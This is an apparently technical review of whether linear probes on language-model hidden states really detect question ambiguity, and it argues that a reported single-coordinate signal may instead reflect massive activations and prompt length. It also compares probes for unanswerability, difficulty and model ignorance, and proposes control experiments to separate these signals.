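It is easy to write questions whose length is a misleading cue to their ambiguity. "What is the name of the city that serves as the capital?" has twelve words but is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a country, while "Who wrote Hamlet?" is clear in three. If a probe classified hundreds of such questions correctly, that would be better evidence that it detects ambiguity than one more percentage point of accuracy on AmbigQA.

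Transfer between datasets is relevant to the third claim, but it can't replace these baselines. Zhang and colleagues report that probes restricted to a few coordinates transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA. In both datasets, though, the clear question is usually the ambiguous one with details such as names or dates added, so a probe that detected those additions would transfer too.

### Ambiguous as asked, clear as asked

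Zhang and colleagues have one piece of evidence against the idea that their probes only detect edited text. The same restricted probes classified 89% to 99% of TriviaQA's quiz questions as clear, depending on the model and the probe's training dataset, although nobody had rewritten those questions. If the probes classified questions as clear only when an annotator had edited them, they should have classified most of these as ambiguous.

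The test contains no questions labeled ambiguous, so a probe that called every question clear would score 100%. A probe that relied on detail or polish would also do well, because quiz questions tend to have both. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the questions are.

One way to close the gap is to vary ambiguity and wording independently. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) use such a design in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* to study what makes activations similar. They compare sentences that share a word but not its meaning, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, with sentences that share a meaning but use different words. In all nine models they tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing the word made activations more similar than sharing the meaning did. They measured neurons inside the layers, not the hidden states that ambiguity probes use, but their results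 suggest that a probe could readily detect differences in wording.

For the All-Star question, the same design gives four versions:

| | Careless wording | Careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" | "Who won the MVP award at the annual All-Star game in 2018?" |
| Clear | "Who won MVP at NBA All-Star game 2018?" | "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" |

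Zhang and colleagues' data contain only the top-left and bottom-right versions, which differ in both ambiguity and polish. The careful ambiguous version has twelve words, two more than the careful clear one, but doesn't name the sport. A probe should separate the rows of the table if it detects ambiguity and the columns if it detects polish.

CV-MedBench lacks the same two combinations. It has no vague questions in exam style, such as "A 23-year-old woman presents with dysuria. What is the most appropriate pharmacotherapy?", which leaves out whether she is pregnant. It also has no complete questions in everyday language, such as one from a user who says that she is 22 weeks pregnant, that it has burned to pee since yesterday, and that she has no fever or back pain. The second gap matters more in practice, because a system whose probe relied on exam style would ask such users for details they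 had already given.

Even carefully balanced rewritten questions may differ from what people actually type. The decisive comparison would use questions that were ambiguous or clear as originally asked. AmbigQA already contains both, in the original wording of Google searches. Researchers would match each clear question with an ambiguous one of the same length in tokens, ideally with the same question word and a similar number of names and dates. They would then train the probe, along with a word-based classifier and a separate text model such as E5, on the same questions. The development and test questions are better for testing because annotators checked their labels more thoroughly.

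Without paired questions, a probe could also use differences in topic. The word-based classifier could use them too, so its score would indicate how much topic contributes to accuracy.

AmbigQA is large enough for this comparison. Su and Cardie's sample alone had 425 clear questions. Pairing each with an ambiguous question would give 850 test questions, enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within about three points. Label errors would limit any detector's measured accuracy. If annotators had overlooked a second answer for 15% of the questions labeled clear, even a perfect detector would score only 92.5%.

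If the probe stayed near 90% while the word-based classifier fell to about 60%, the second claim would be secure for questions that people really ask. If both fell to between 60% and 70%, most of the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report would have come from the rewriting. The probe's accuracy seems most likely to fall between these two cases, like the 77% that Riedler and colleagues' probe reached on ClearVQA.

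## Whether a few neurons carry the signal

A probe that reads thousands of coordinates can add up many weak cues, which makes it hard to tell what it detects. Zhang and colleagues report that far fewer coordinates are enough. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, a probe that reads a single coordinate of the averaged hidden state is almost as accurate as one that reads them all. For Llama 3.1 8B, three coordinates suffice. They call these coordinates ambiguity-encoding neurons, or AENs. (In most research on neural networks, a neuron is a unit inside a feed-forward layer, whereas an AEN is one of the numbers that make up the hidden state.)

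A single number that tracked ambiguity would be easy to monitor, and Zhang and colleagues also try to change the models' replies by adjusting the AENs. But Mistral's AEN, coordinate 2070, had already appeared in research on a different subject. This coordinate takes a huge and nearly constant value at one or a few tokens of a text, often the first. Averaging the coordinate over a prompt divides that value by the number of tokens, so the AEN might be measuring the prompt's length.

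### How Zhang and colleagues find the neurons

The search starts from the full probe at layer 14. Zhang and colleagues rank the coordinates by the absolute size of their weights, $|w_i|$, and add random noise to the top $k$ coordinates of each averaged vector:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They measure how much the probe's accuracy falls for different values of $k$ and define the AENs as the top $k$ coordinates for which the fall is largest. They then train a new logistic regression on those coordinates alone.

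The noise test adds less to the ranking than it seems to. Adding noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to coordinate $i$ changes the probe's weighted sum by $w_i\epsilon_i$, which has a standard deviation of $|w_i|\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 3, the noise typically shifts the sum by about 6 when the coordinate's weight is 2, but by about 1.5 when it is 0.5. Noise in heavily weighted coordinates therefore disrupts the probe most, whether or not those coordinates hold information that the others lack.

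Zhang and colleagues do not report $\sigma$. Taken literally, their rule would favor a large $k$, because adding noise to another coordinate increases the disturbance. They say they also looked for a sharp fall in accuracy, which is presumably how they chose one coordinate for Mistral and Gemma and three for Llama.

Retraining on the AENs alone is more informative. With one coordinate, the probe amounts to a single cut-off, with ambiguous questions on one side and clear ones on the other. These are the accuracies:

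| Model | AENs | AmbigQA, AENs only | AmbigQA, full probe | SituatedQA, AENs only | SituatedQA, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 90.30% | 93.30% | 92.35% | 94.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 88.60% | 90.65% | 94.00% | 95.40% |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 92.00% | 95.25% | 96.90% | 97.10% |

Discarding more than 99.9% of the coordinates lowers accuracy by at most 3.25 percentage points. A probe on a single Gemma coordinate misclassifies 62 of the 2,000 SituatedQA test questions, four more than the full probe.

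Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates instead of being spread across the hidden state. Their results show that a probe can detect ambiguity from the AENs alone, but not that it needs them, because other coordinates might carry the same information. One could test this by removing the AENs, training a new probe on the remaining coordinates and checking whether its accuracy falls. The noise test can't answer this because it disturbs a probe that already relies on the AENs, without retraining it.

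The AENs recur across datasets, which is very unlikely to be luck. Coordinate 2070 has the largest weight for Mistral on both AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and 1995 has the largest for Gemma on both. For Llama, the same three coordinates lead both lists in the same order. Below the AENs, the lists for Mistral and Gemma have nothing in common: their second to fifth coordinates are all different. (Llama's fourth coordinate, 4055, does recur.)

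Zhang and colleagues also train AEN probes on one dataset and test them on the other, and they describe the transfer as robust. For Mistral and Gemma, transfer requires only that a cut-off fitted to one dataset also work on the other.

Mistral's AEN probe classifies 98.5% of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions as clear when trained on AmbigQA and 96.0% when trained on SituatedQA. The figures are 89.9% and 90.6% for Llama, and 89.2% and 88.7% for Gemma.

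### Massive activations

Most of the numbers in a hidden state are small, but a few can be very large. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median.

Massive activations occur in very few coordinates and at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear in two other coordinates and only at the first token. The coordinates don't change with the text.

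The values hardly depend on the text either. Across 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average.

Sun and colleagues tested what the values do by changing them while the model ran. Setting four of them to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five language tasks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages over many texts left it at 69%. Accuracy therefore depends on the values being large, but hardly on their small variations. Later layers attend heavily to the tokens that hold these values and receive nearly the same information from them each time, so the effect is like adding a constant.

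A massive activation usually arises in one early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes it mainly to that layer's feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each later layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the large value persists through most of the model.

Sun and colleagues mostly gave models plain text, but models normally receive a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, tested several model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, and found that this token always has massive activations when it comes first. Without the token, Mistral had massive activations only at the first delimiter, such as a period. Adding the token moved them from there to the beginning of the text.

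Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the beginning token's hidden state contains no information about the question that follows.

### Which coordinates match

Sun and colleagues locate Mistral-7B's massive activations in coordinate 2070, the same coordinate that Zhang and colleagues later named as Mistral's AEN. A coordinate chosen at random from the model's 4,096 would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching.

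Sun and colleagues examined the first version of the model and an instruction-tuned second version, while Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned third version. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the third version has massive activations but did not list their coordinates.

However, the coordinates of massive activations tend to stay the same after further training. Sun and colleagues found that instruction tuning left the positions and values largely unchanged. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a descendant of LLaMA2-7B that was further trained to process images, still has its massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533. It would be surprising if Mistral's massive activations had moved and the AEN matched their old coordinate by coincidence.

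The evidence for the other models is less complete:

| Model | AENs | Published evidence on massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | Present in coordinate 2070 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | Present in Llama 3 8B, with coordinates plotted but not listed in the text |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | Present if the prompt has a beginning token, with no coordinates listed |

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows that in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the beginning token attracts attention and develops an unusually large hidden state. One could check whether coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 are responsible by comparing them with Sun and colleagues' plot of Llama 3 8B or by running the model. Oh and colleagues list numbers for Llama 3 8B, including 2427, 198 and 12657, but these identify units inside a feed-forward layer; the hidden state has only 4,096 coordinates, so 12657 could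 not be one of them. The list therefore can't be used to confirm or rule out a match with the AENs.

For Gemma 7B, Owen and colleagues found massive activations only when the prompt included the beginning token. They tested how much these activations matter by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Setting the activations to zero raised perplexity from 6.4 to more than $10^{24}$, but replacing them with their averages left it at 6.4. Gemma therefore has at least one coordinate with such activations, which may or may not be coordinate 1995.

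### How averaging turns a constant into a measure of length

Let $M$ be the massive activation at the first token, and let $r$ be the average value of the same coordinate over the other $T-1$ tokens. Mean pooling then gives

$$z_i = \frac{1}{T}\left(M + \sum_{t=2}^{T} h_{t,i}\right) = \frac{M}{T} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,r$$

If $M$ is much larger than the values at the other tokens, the coordinate's average is close to $M/T$. Because $M$ is constant, the average depends mainly on $T$, the number of tokens.

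Suppose $M$ is 330 and the other tokens average zero. The mean is then 330/11 = 30 for an ambiguous question with 11 tokens and 330/15 = 22 for its 15-token rewrite. A cut-off of 26 separates the two and corresponds to a length of 330/26, or about 12.7 tokens. The probe would therefore classify every question of up to 12 tokens as ambiguous and every longer one as clear.

The content of the question would hardly affect the score. If the other tokens averaged 0.5 instead of zero, the 11-token question would score 30.5 instead of 30. The other ten tokens would have to average −4.4 to lower the score from 30 to 26. Adding four tokens would lower it twice as much, to 22.

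This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found by far the largest differences in the AENs when they compared each highly ranked coordinate's average for ambiguous and clear questions. In the example, the difference is 8, while the median magnitude in the models that Sun and colleagues measured is 0.2 to 0.4. A coordinate with huge values can easily have the largest difference, even if it separates the two kinds of question no better than the others. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's spread would give a fairer comparison.

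The size of a coordinate's values also affects its weight. If all weights start at zero and the classes are equally large, the first training step makes each weight proportional to the difference between the class averages. A massive coordinate therefore ranks at the top after that step if the classes differ in question length. This advantage may disappear with longer training, because a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to affect the probe's output. Whether it stays at the top depends on the penalty and on when training stops, neither of which Zhang and colleagues report.

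The derivation assumes that only the first token has an extreme value in the coordinate, which is not true of every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a coordinate in Qwen3-235B-A22B that is massive at the first token and also consistently large at most other tokens. The average of such a coordinate would not shrink in proportion to the prompt's length, and the other tokens could contribute real information about the question.

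### How well the length explanation fits

The explanation that AENs measure length is an inference from published coordinate numbers, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor the studies of massive activations test it. It has to account for the same results as the explanation that AENs measure ambiguity.

The signal appears early, which supports the explanation that the probes detect length. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' probes levels off before layer 5, and Gemma's AEN probe is already over 90% accurate by layer 2. Sun and colleagues found that Mistral's massive activations appear at layer 2, and Oh and colleagues traced those of Llama 3 8B to the same layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* adds that the affected token's hidden state changes little after that, which would keep probe accuracy steady. But other simple cues in the wording would also be available early, so the timing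 does not favor length over them.

Recurrence across datasets fits both explanations, because a real ambiguity coordinate should recur and so should one with massive activations, whose position does not depend on the text. However, the length explanation predicts very few such coordinates, which is what Zhang and colleagues found. Transfer between datasets also fits both explanations, as long as the clear questions are longer in both datasets.

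The main problem with the length explanation is that length alone probably can't account for the accuracy of the probes. A probe that uses only $M/T$ cannot beat the best classifier based on the number of tokens. Judging by AmbigQA's published examples, a length cut-off would be about 60% accurate, but Mistral's AEN reaches 90.3%. If question lengths have a standard deviation of three words, reaching that accuracy from length alone would require an average gap of nearly eight words between clear and ambiguous questions. If Gemma's AEN is also massive, its 96.9% on SituatedQA would require a gap of about eleven words, but a phrase such as "as of 2017" adds only three.

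The rest of the accuracy could come from real information about ambiguity in the same coordinate, but only if the values at the other tokens are large enough to be detectable despite the effect of length. Sun and colleagues measured a largest activation of 7,100 in Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, and Oh and colleagues found that Mistral's largest activations are roughly a tenth of that size. If $M$ is 700, going from 13 to 14 tokens lowers the average from about 54 to 50. For the question's content to have the same effect, the average over all the other tokens would have to change by about 4. In Mixtral, about nine in ten activations are no larger than 1. Unless coordinate 2070 is also unusual at ordinary tokens, differences in length would affect the average far more than any information about ambiguity.

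The published facts are therefore inconsistent. Mistral's AEN should be little more than a measure of length, but length does not seem to separate the questions nearly well enough. The length gap in Zhang and colleagues' data may be larger than the AmbigQA examples suggest. Each ambiguous question has several rewrites, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose one. Counting tokens instead of words could also change the gap, because a single year or unfamiliar name can take several tokens.

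Some prompts may also contain more than one massive activation. Sun and colleagues found that Mistral-7B has them at delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of". Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their prompts had a beginning token. Without one, the coordinate's average could jump whenever a question contained one of these words or delimiters. "As of 2017" contains "of", so the AEN could then detect the phrase without measuring length or ambiguity.

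The TriviaQA result is also hard to explain by length alone. If Mistral's AmbigQA-trained probe measured only length, 985 of the 1,000 quiz questions would have to be longer than its cut-off for it to classify 98.5% as clear. Assuming a standard deviation of five words, the average question would have to be about eleven words longer than the cut-off. With a cut-off of ten or eleven words, the average would be more than 20, which seems long for a quiz question. If the AENs in Llama and Gemma also measured length, their results of around 90% would require an average of about 17 words.

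The TriviaQA result is not strong evidence that the probe detects ambiguity either. Mistral's accuracy and F1 on AmbigQA imply that its AEN probe classified at most about 96% of the rewrites as clear, even though annotators had written them to allow only one answer. It classified a larger share of TriviaQA's quiz questions as clear, although nobody had rewritten those. Quiz questions may be clearer than the rewrites, or they may have more of whatever surface feature the coordinate responds to.

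Coordinate 2070 seems more likely to reflect the form of the prompt, such as its length or the presence of certain tokens, than to represent ambiguity, because it exactly matches a known massive activation. But nobody has shown which feature of the prompt produces 90% accuracy. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in Llama and Gemma, where the AENs have not been confirmed to be massive activations.

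### What would settle the question

The most direct test is to leave the first token out of the average:

$$z_i' = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} h_{t,i}$$

This removes $M$ completely. In the worked example, the 11-token question and the 15-token question would both score zero, and a probe on that coordinate would do no better than guessing. If the AENs' accuracy fell to around 50% in the real models, the signal must have come from the first token, which contains nothing about the question. If it stayed near 90%, the coordinate would carry information from the question itself, and the length explanation would be wrong. Researchers would have to retrain the probe, because the old cut-off would not fit the new averages. They should also look for massive activations at other tokens and leave those out in a second run.

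The full probe should go through the same test. If its accuracy stayed above 90% while that of the AENs collapsed, the hidden states would still distinguish the two sets of questions, but the claim that one to three coordinates carry the signal would fail.

An even easier test would be to count tokens. A logistic regression given only $1/T$, trained on the same 800 questions and tested on the same 2,000, would show how well length alone predicts ambiguity. If it reached 90% on AmbigQA, length would account for Mistral's AEN almost entirely. If it reached only 60%, as the examples suggest it would, length could not be the main reason for the AEN's accuracy. One could also plot coordinate 2070 against $1/T$. If the length explanation is right, ambiguous and clear questions would fall close to the same straight line.

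A third test adds "Could you tell me" to the start of an ambiguous question, which makes it about four tokens longer but no less ambiguous. In the worked example, the score would fall from 30 to 22 and the probe would classify the question as clear. A probe that detects ambiguity should give nearly the same score with or without the added words. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of the same length would also test whether the probe detects ambiguity or only length.

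Even if the length explanation is right, it does not apply in this form to Liu and colleagues' medical probes or to Riedler and colleagues' probes on questions about images, because both use only the final token.

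## Whether the signal is specific to ambiguity

A probe could pass every test for length and wording without detecting ambiguity itself. If hidden states contain a general sign that a good answer is unlikely, a probe trained on ambiguous and clear questions might learn that sign instead. The sign could be present for an ambiguous question like "What's the capital?", but also for a clear question about an obscure football player whose statistics the model never learned, or about who ran Google before it existed. A system that used the probe would then ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

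Researchers have trained separate probes for unanswerable questions, difficult questions and questions the model is about to get wrong. All of them work to some degree.

### Unanswerable questions

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models questions with passages that sometimes lacked the answer. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The models usually answered even when the passage lacked the answer, unless the prompt mentioned that this could happen.

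A logistic regression trained on 800 examples could distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with an F1 of 76 to 90 for the unanswerable class. Slobodkin and colleagues compare this with a probe on the first layer, which scores 15 to 48, but that is a weak baseline. Labelling every question unanswerable would score 67 on SQuAD, 57 on MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions, where most questions are unanswerable. The probe beats these scores by 16 to 24 points on SQuAD and MuSiQue, but by only four to six on Natural Questions. It also uses the hidden state of the first generated token, so it may partly detect how the reply begins.

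Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used only hidden states from before the reply. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose passages cover topics not found on the web. At each layer, and at each formatting token after the question, they computed the difference between the two classes' mean hidden states. They then chose the direction that, when added to the model's hidden states, most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". The chosen layers were near the middle of each model.

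They compared this direction with a logistic regression. The table gives each method's average F1 score, first for tests on the training dataset and then for tests on the other three. Each F1 score is itself an average over the answerable and unanswerable classes.

| Method | Llama, same dataset | Llama, other datasets | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.7 | 68.6 |
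| Difference between means | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Difference between means, new cut-off | 83.7 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 79.2 |

Logistic regression does better than the difference between means on familiar data but loses about 20 points on other datasets. The difference between means loses only 2 to 3 points if its cut-off is reset using labeled questions from the new dataset. Without a new cut-off, it beats logistic regression by 3 to 4 points on other datasets. The comparison doesn't include logistic regression with a new cut-off, so much of the gap in the last row may come from the cut-off rather than a better direction.

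The direction also responds to questions that no passage could settle. Lavi and colleagues tested it on SelfAware, where questions are unanswerable because, for example, they are subjective, lack a scientific consensus or involve too many variables. With new cut-offs, F1 was 71 to 79. It was only 59 to 62 on CREPE, which contains questions with false assumptions. A question with "too many variables" seems similar to one that leaves out necessary information, so the direction might well respond to ambiguous questions too. This is more likely because Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on how readily the model answers, whatever the reason for declining.

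The direction probably doesn't mainly track ambiguity, though. In Natural Questions, both the answerable and the unanswerable examples use Google searches, and Min and colleagues found over half of such searches ambiguous. If ambiguous searches are about equally common in both classes, detecting them would not help separate the classes. One unanswerable example pairs "when did the nba add the three point line ?" with a passage about a soccer league. The question is clear, and a model may even know that the answer is 1979. The example is unanswerable because the passage doesn't contain the answer.

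### Questions the model will get wrong

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on other kinds of question, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country a city is in, and 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people.

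Classifiers trained only on the text of the questions, represented by vectors from a separate OpenAI model, beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the probe. But on the questions about cities, the text classifier fell to 0.66 while the probe scored 0.73. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics are hard for the model. The probe transferred better, which suggests that hidden states also contain some information about what the model knows.

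The probe fails to transfer to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its AUROC is between 0.50 and 0.60. Hidden states do carry information about success in mathematics, since the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on such problems predict it. But the signal that predicts a correct answer to a mathematics problem seems to differ from the one that predicts a correct birth year. If a probe trained on ambiguous questions failed to transfer to unknown facts, that would therefore be weak evidence that it is specific to ambiguity, since even probes for correctness can fail to transfer between domains.

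Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as incorrect when training the probe. The probe still gave these questions lower scores than the ones the models got wrong, so it may measure something like confidence. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest.

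"Victoria (Royal Family from Germany)" was at the other extreme, and Mistral replied that it didn't know. The expected answer was 1840, the birth year of the Victoria who became German Empress. But she had a daughter, also called Victoria, born in 1866, so the question is ambiguous. The low score could reflect missing information about the empress's birth year or uncertainty about which Victoria the question meant, and the answer would be labeled "incorrect" in either case.

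There is some evidence that at least one ambiguity probe does not flag questions just because the model doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues also used TriviaQA and the same version of Mistral. Their probe on coordinate 2070, trained on AmbigQA, classified 15 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions as ambiguous. Mistral probably got many of the 1,000 wrong, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which models give plenty of wrong answers. If it got 300 wrong, the probe flagged at most 15 of them, or 5%. The same calculation is less informative for Llama, whose probe flagged 101 questions and so could have flagged about a third of the errors.

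The same result would occur if the probes were detecting prompt length, which doesn't depend on what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on probes restricted to the AENs, so the full probes might behave differently.

Ambiguity and correctness also become detectable at different layers. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, early layers predicted correctness poorly, and the best layers were in the second half of the model. The performance of Zhang and colleagues' ambiguity probes levels off before layer 5, so they need little of the later computation that predicting correctness seems to require. This suggests that the ambiguity probes rely on a different signal, though that signal could be a surface cue.

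### Hard questions

Difficulty also covers more than one property. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the same 4,000 or so competition problems to predict both how hard students find a problem and how often the model solves it. The rank correlations were over 0.8 for student difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, predictions of its success became worse when it reasoned for longer. The correlation fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. On a wider set of mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between these settings, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because, with longer reasoning, the result depends more on the reasoning itself and less on the model's state before it starts.

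Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, predict question difficulty from the last layer's hidden state before the reply begins. Their predictor is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It learns to estimate the quality of the final answer from each hidden state as the model writes its reply, and is then applied to the initial state. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, its AUROC was 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.92 for InternVL3-8B. When they asked the two models how difficult the questions were, the AUROC was 0.50 and 0.56, respectively.

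Their definition of a hard question would include many ambiguous ones. A question counts as easy only if the model answers it correctly all three times. Suppose a model knows both Clay Matthews figures and picks one at random each time, but the dataset accepts only the son's 91.5. The chance of three correct answers is 1 in 8, so the question would usually be labeled hard even though the model knows the accepted answer. A probe trained on such labels could respond to ambiguity because the labels don't separate it from difficulty.

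Uncertainty and difficulty can also diverge within a single answer. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on mathematics problems that people had rated for difficulty. The probe's scores for individual tokens differed substantially from an entropy-based measure of uncertainty.

### How ambiguity and ignorance come apart

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report that standard measures of a model's uncertainty work well on questions without ambiguity but fall to nearly random performance on ambiguous ones. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the correct distribution of answers and $q$ the model's distribution. One way to measure how far the model is from the truth is the divergence

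$$D = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

If half of the people who ask about Clay Matthews mean the father and half mean the son, $p$ gives each figure a probability of 0.5. A model that also gives each figure 0.5 has zero divergence, but its answers have 1 bit of entropy. A model that has learned little about the father might give the son's figure 99% of the time. Its answers have only 0.08 bits of entropy, but its divergence is 2.33 bits. An entropy-based measure would rate the less informed model as more reliable.

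When a question is clear, all of $p$ is on one answer, so a model that matches $p$ has zero entropy. Any spread in a model's answers is then a sign of ignorance, though a model can also put all its probability on a wrong answer. When a question may be ambiguous, the same spread could match $p$ exactly.

*MAQA* (2024) found that several uncertainty measures lost much more AUROC on questions that asked for several answers, such as a list, than on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The paper's explanation is that most ambiguous questions still ask for one answer. A model that settles on one reading behaves much as it would with a clear question, so its answers would vary less than its answers to a request for a list.

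Nahum and colleagues use the term "epistemic leakage" for the reverse problem, in which a model's ignorance distorts measures of ambiguity based on its answers. To reduce it, they compare the possible interpretations of a question rather than the model's answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of ambiguity to measures of uncertainty improved the prediction of errors for every model and dataset it tested. This suggests that the uncertainty measures had not already captured the ambiguity.

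The best evidence that hidden states themselves encode the difference between ignorance and open-endedness comes from Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They studied uncertainty about the next token in ordinary text rather than about the answer to a question. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain how to continue it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and more knowledge would not reduce them to one.

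Nobody knows the true distribution of continuations, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They took tokens that LLaMA 7B was uncertain about, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If LLaMA 30B was almost certain about the token, they labeled the 7B model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. If the 30B model was about as uncertain as the 7B model, they labeled the uncertainty as inherent in the text. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the 7B model's hidden states alone.

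On new Wikipedia articles, the probe's AUROC was 0.94. All the tokens came from the same narrow range of the small model's entropy, so that entropy could hardly help the probe. A classifier based on it alone had an AUROC of 0.54. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the preceding token across the two classes, so the probe could not succeed by relying on the fact that, for example, almost anything can follow a period. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites.

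Those figures exclude borderline cases. Including them for LLaMA 7B, with labels from the 65B model, lowered accuracy from 85% to about 75%. The labels are also imperfect because they count the larger model's uncertainty as inherent even when it comes from missing knowledge. A prompt can also have many good continuations without being ambiguous, such as a request to name a river in France.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tested a method that needs no labels. They gave the small model a possible continuation as a hint and then repeated the original text. The model should tend to copy the hint if it lacks a fact, but less so if it already represents several continuations as possible. This method distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty with an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but failed for Pythia, a family of smaller models.

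### Crossing ambiguity with knowledge

A direct test of specificity would vary ambiguity and the model's knowledge independently:

| | Model knows the facts | Model lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A shared name, with both people's figures known | A shared name, with neither person's figures known |
| Clear | One named person, figure known | One named person, figure unknown |

AmbigQA already has the data this needs, because it lists disambiguated versions of each ambiguous question along with their answers. Researchers would ask the model each version several times and compare its replies with the listed answers. This follows the reasoning of Hou and colleagues, who attribute any uncertainty that remains after clarification to the model itself. A question would go in the left column if the model reliably answered every version correctly and in the right column if it reliably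 failed on all of them. Researchers would analyze questions with mixed results separately. For clear questions, they would only need to check the single answer.

Balancing the four groups matters because ambiguity and ignorance can otherwise be correlated. If a model lacked the facts for 60% of the ambiguous questions but only 20% of the clear ones, a probe that detected only ignorance would still label ambiguity with 70% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' pairs largely avoid this problem because both versions of a question ask about nearly the same facts. Liu and colleagues' medical pairs are more prone to it because deleting a patient's details makes the question vaguer and a correct answer less likely.

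Researchers would then train an ambiguity probe using only questions whose facts the model can recall, and an ignorance probe using only clear questions. They would test each probe on the contrast the other was trained on. If the ambiguity probe is specific, it should not separate clear questions whose facts the model can recall from clear questions whose facts it cannot.

The angle between the two probes helps to predict the result. Let $a$ be the difference between the average hidden states of ambiguous and clear questions, and $k$ the difference between those of unknown and known ones. Suppose also that hidden states spread around their averages by the same amount, $\sigma$, in every direction. A probe that uses $a$ as its weights then separates unknown from known questions by

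$$\frac{a \cdot k}{\lVert a\rVert\,\sigma} = \frac{\lVert k\rVert}{\sigma}\cos\theta$$

standard deviations, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $k$. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose the ambiguity probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on its own contrast and the ignorance probe has 0.80. If scores follow bell curves, there are three instructive cases:

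| Cosine | AUROC of ambiguity probe on unknown vs. known | AUROC of ignorance probe on ambiguous vs. clear | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Separate signals |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Partly shared |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.93 | Nearly the same signal |

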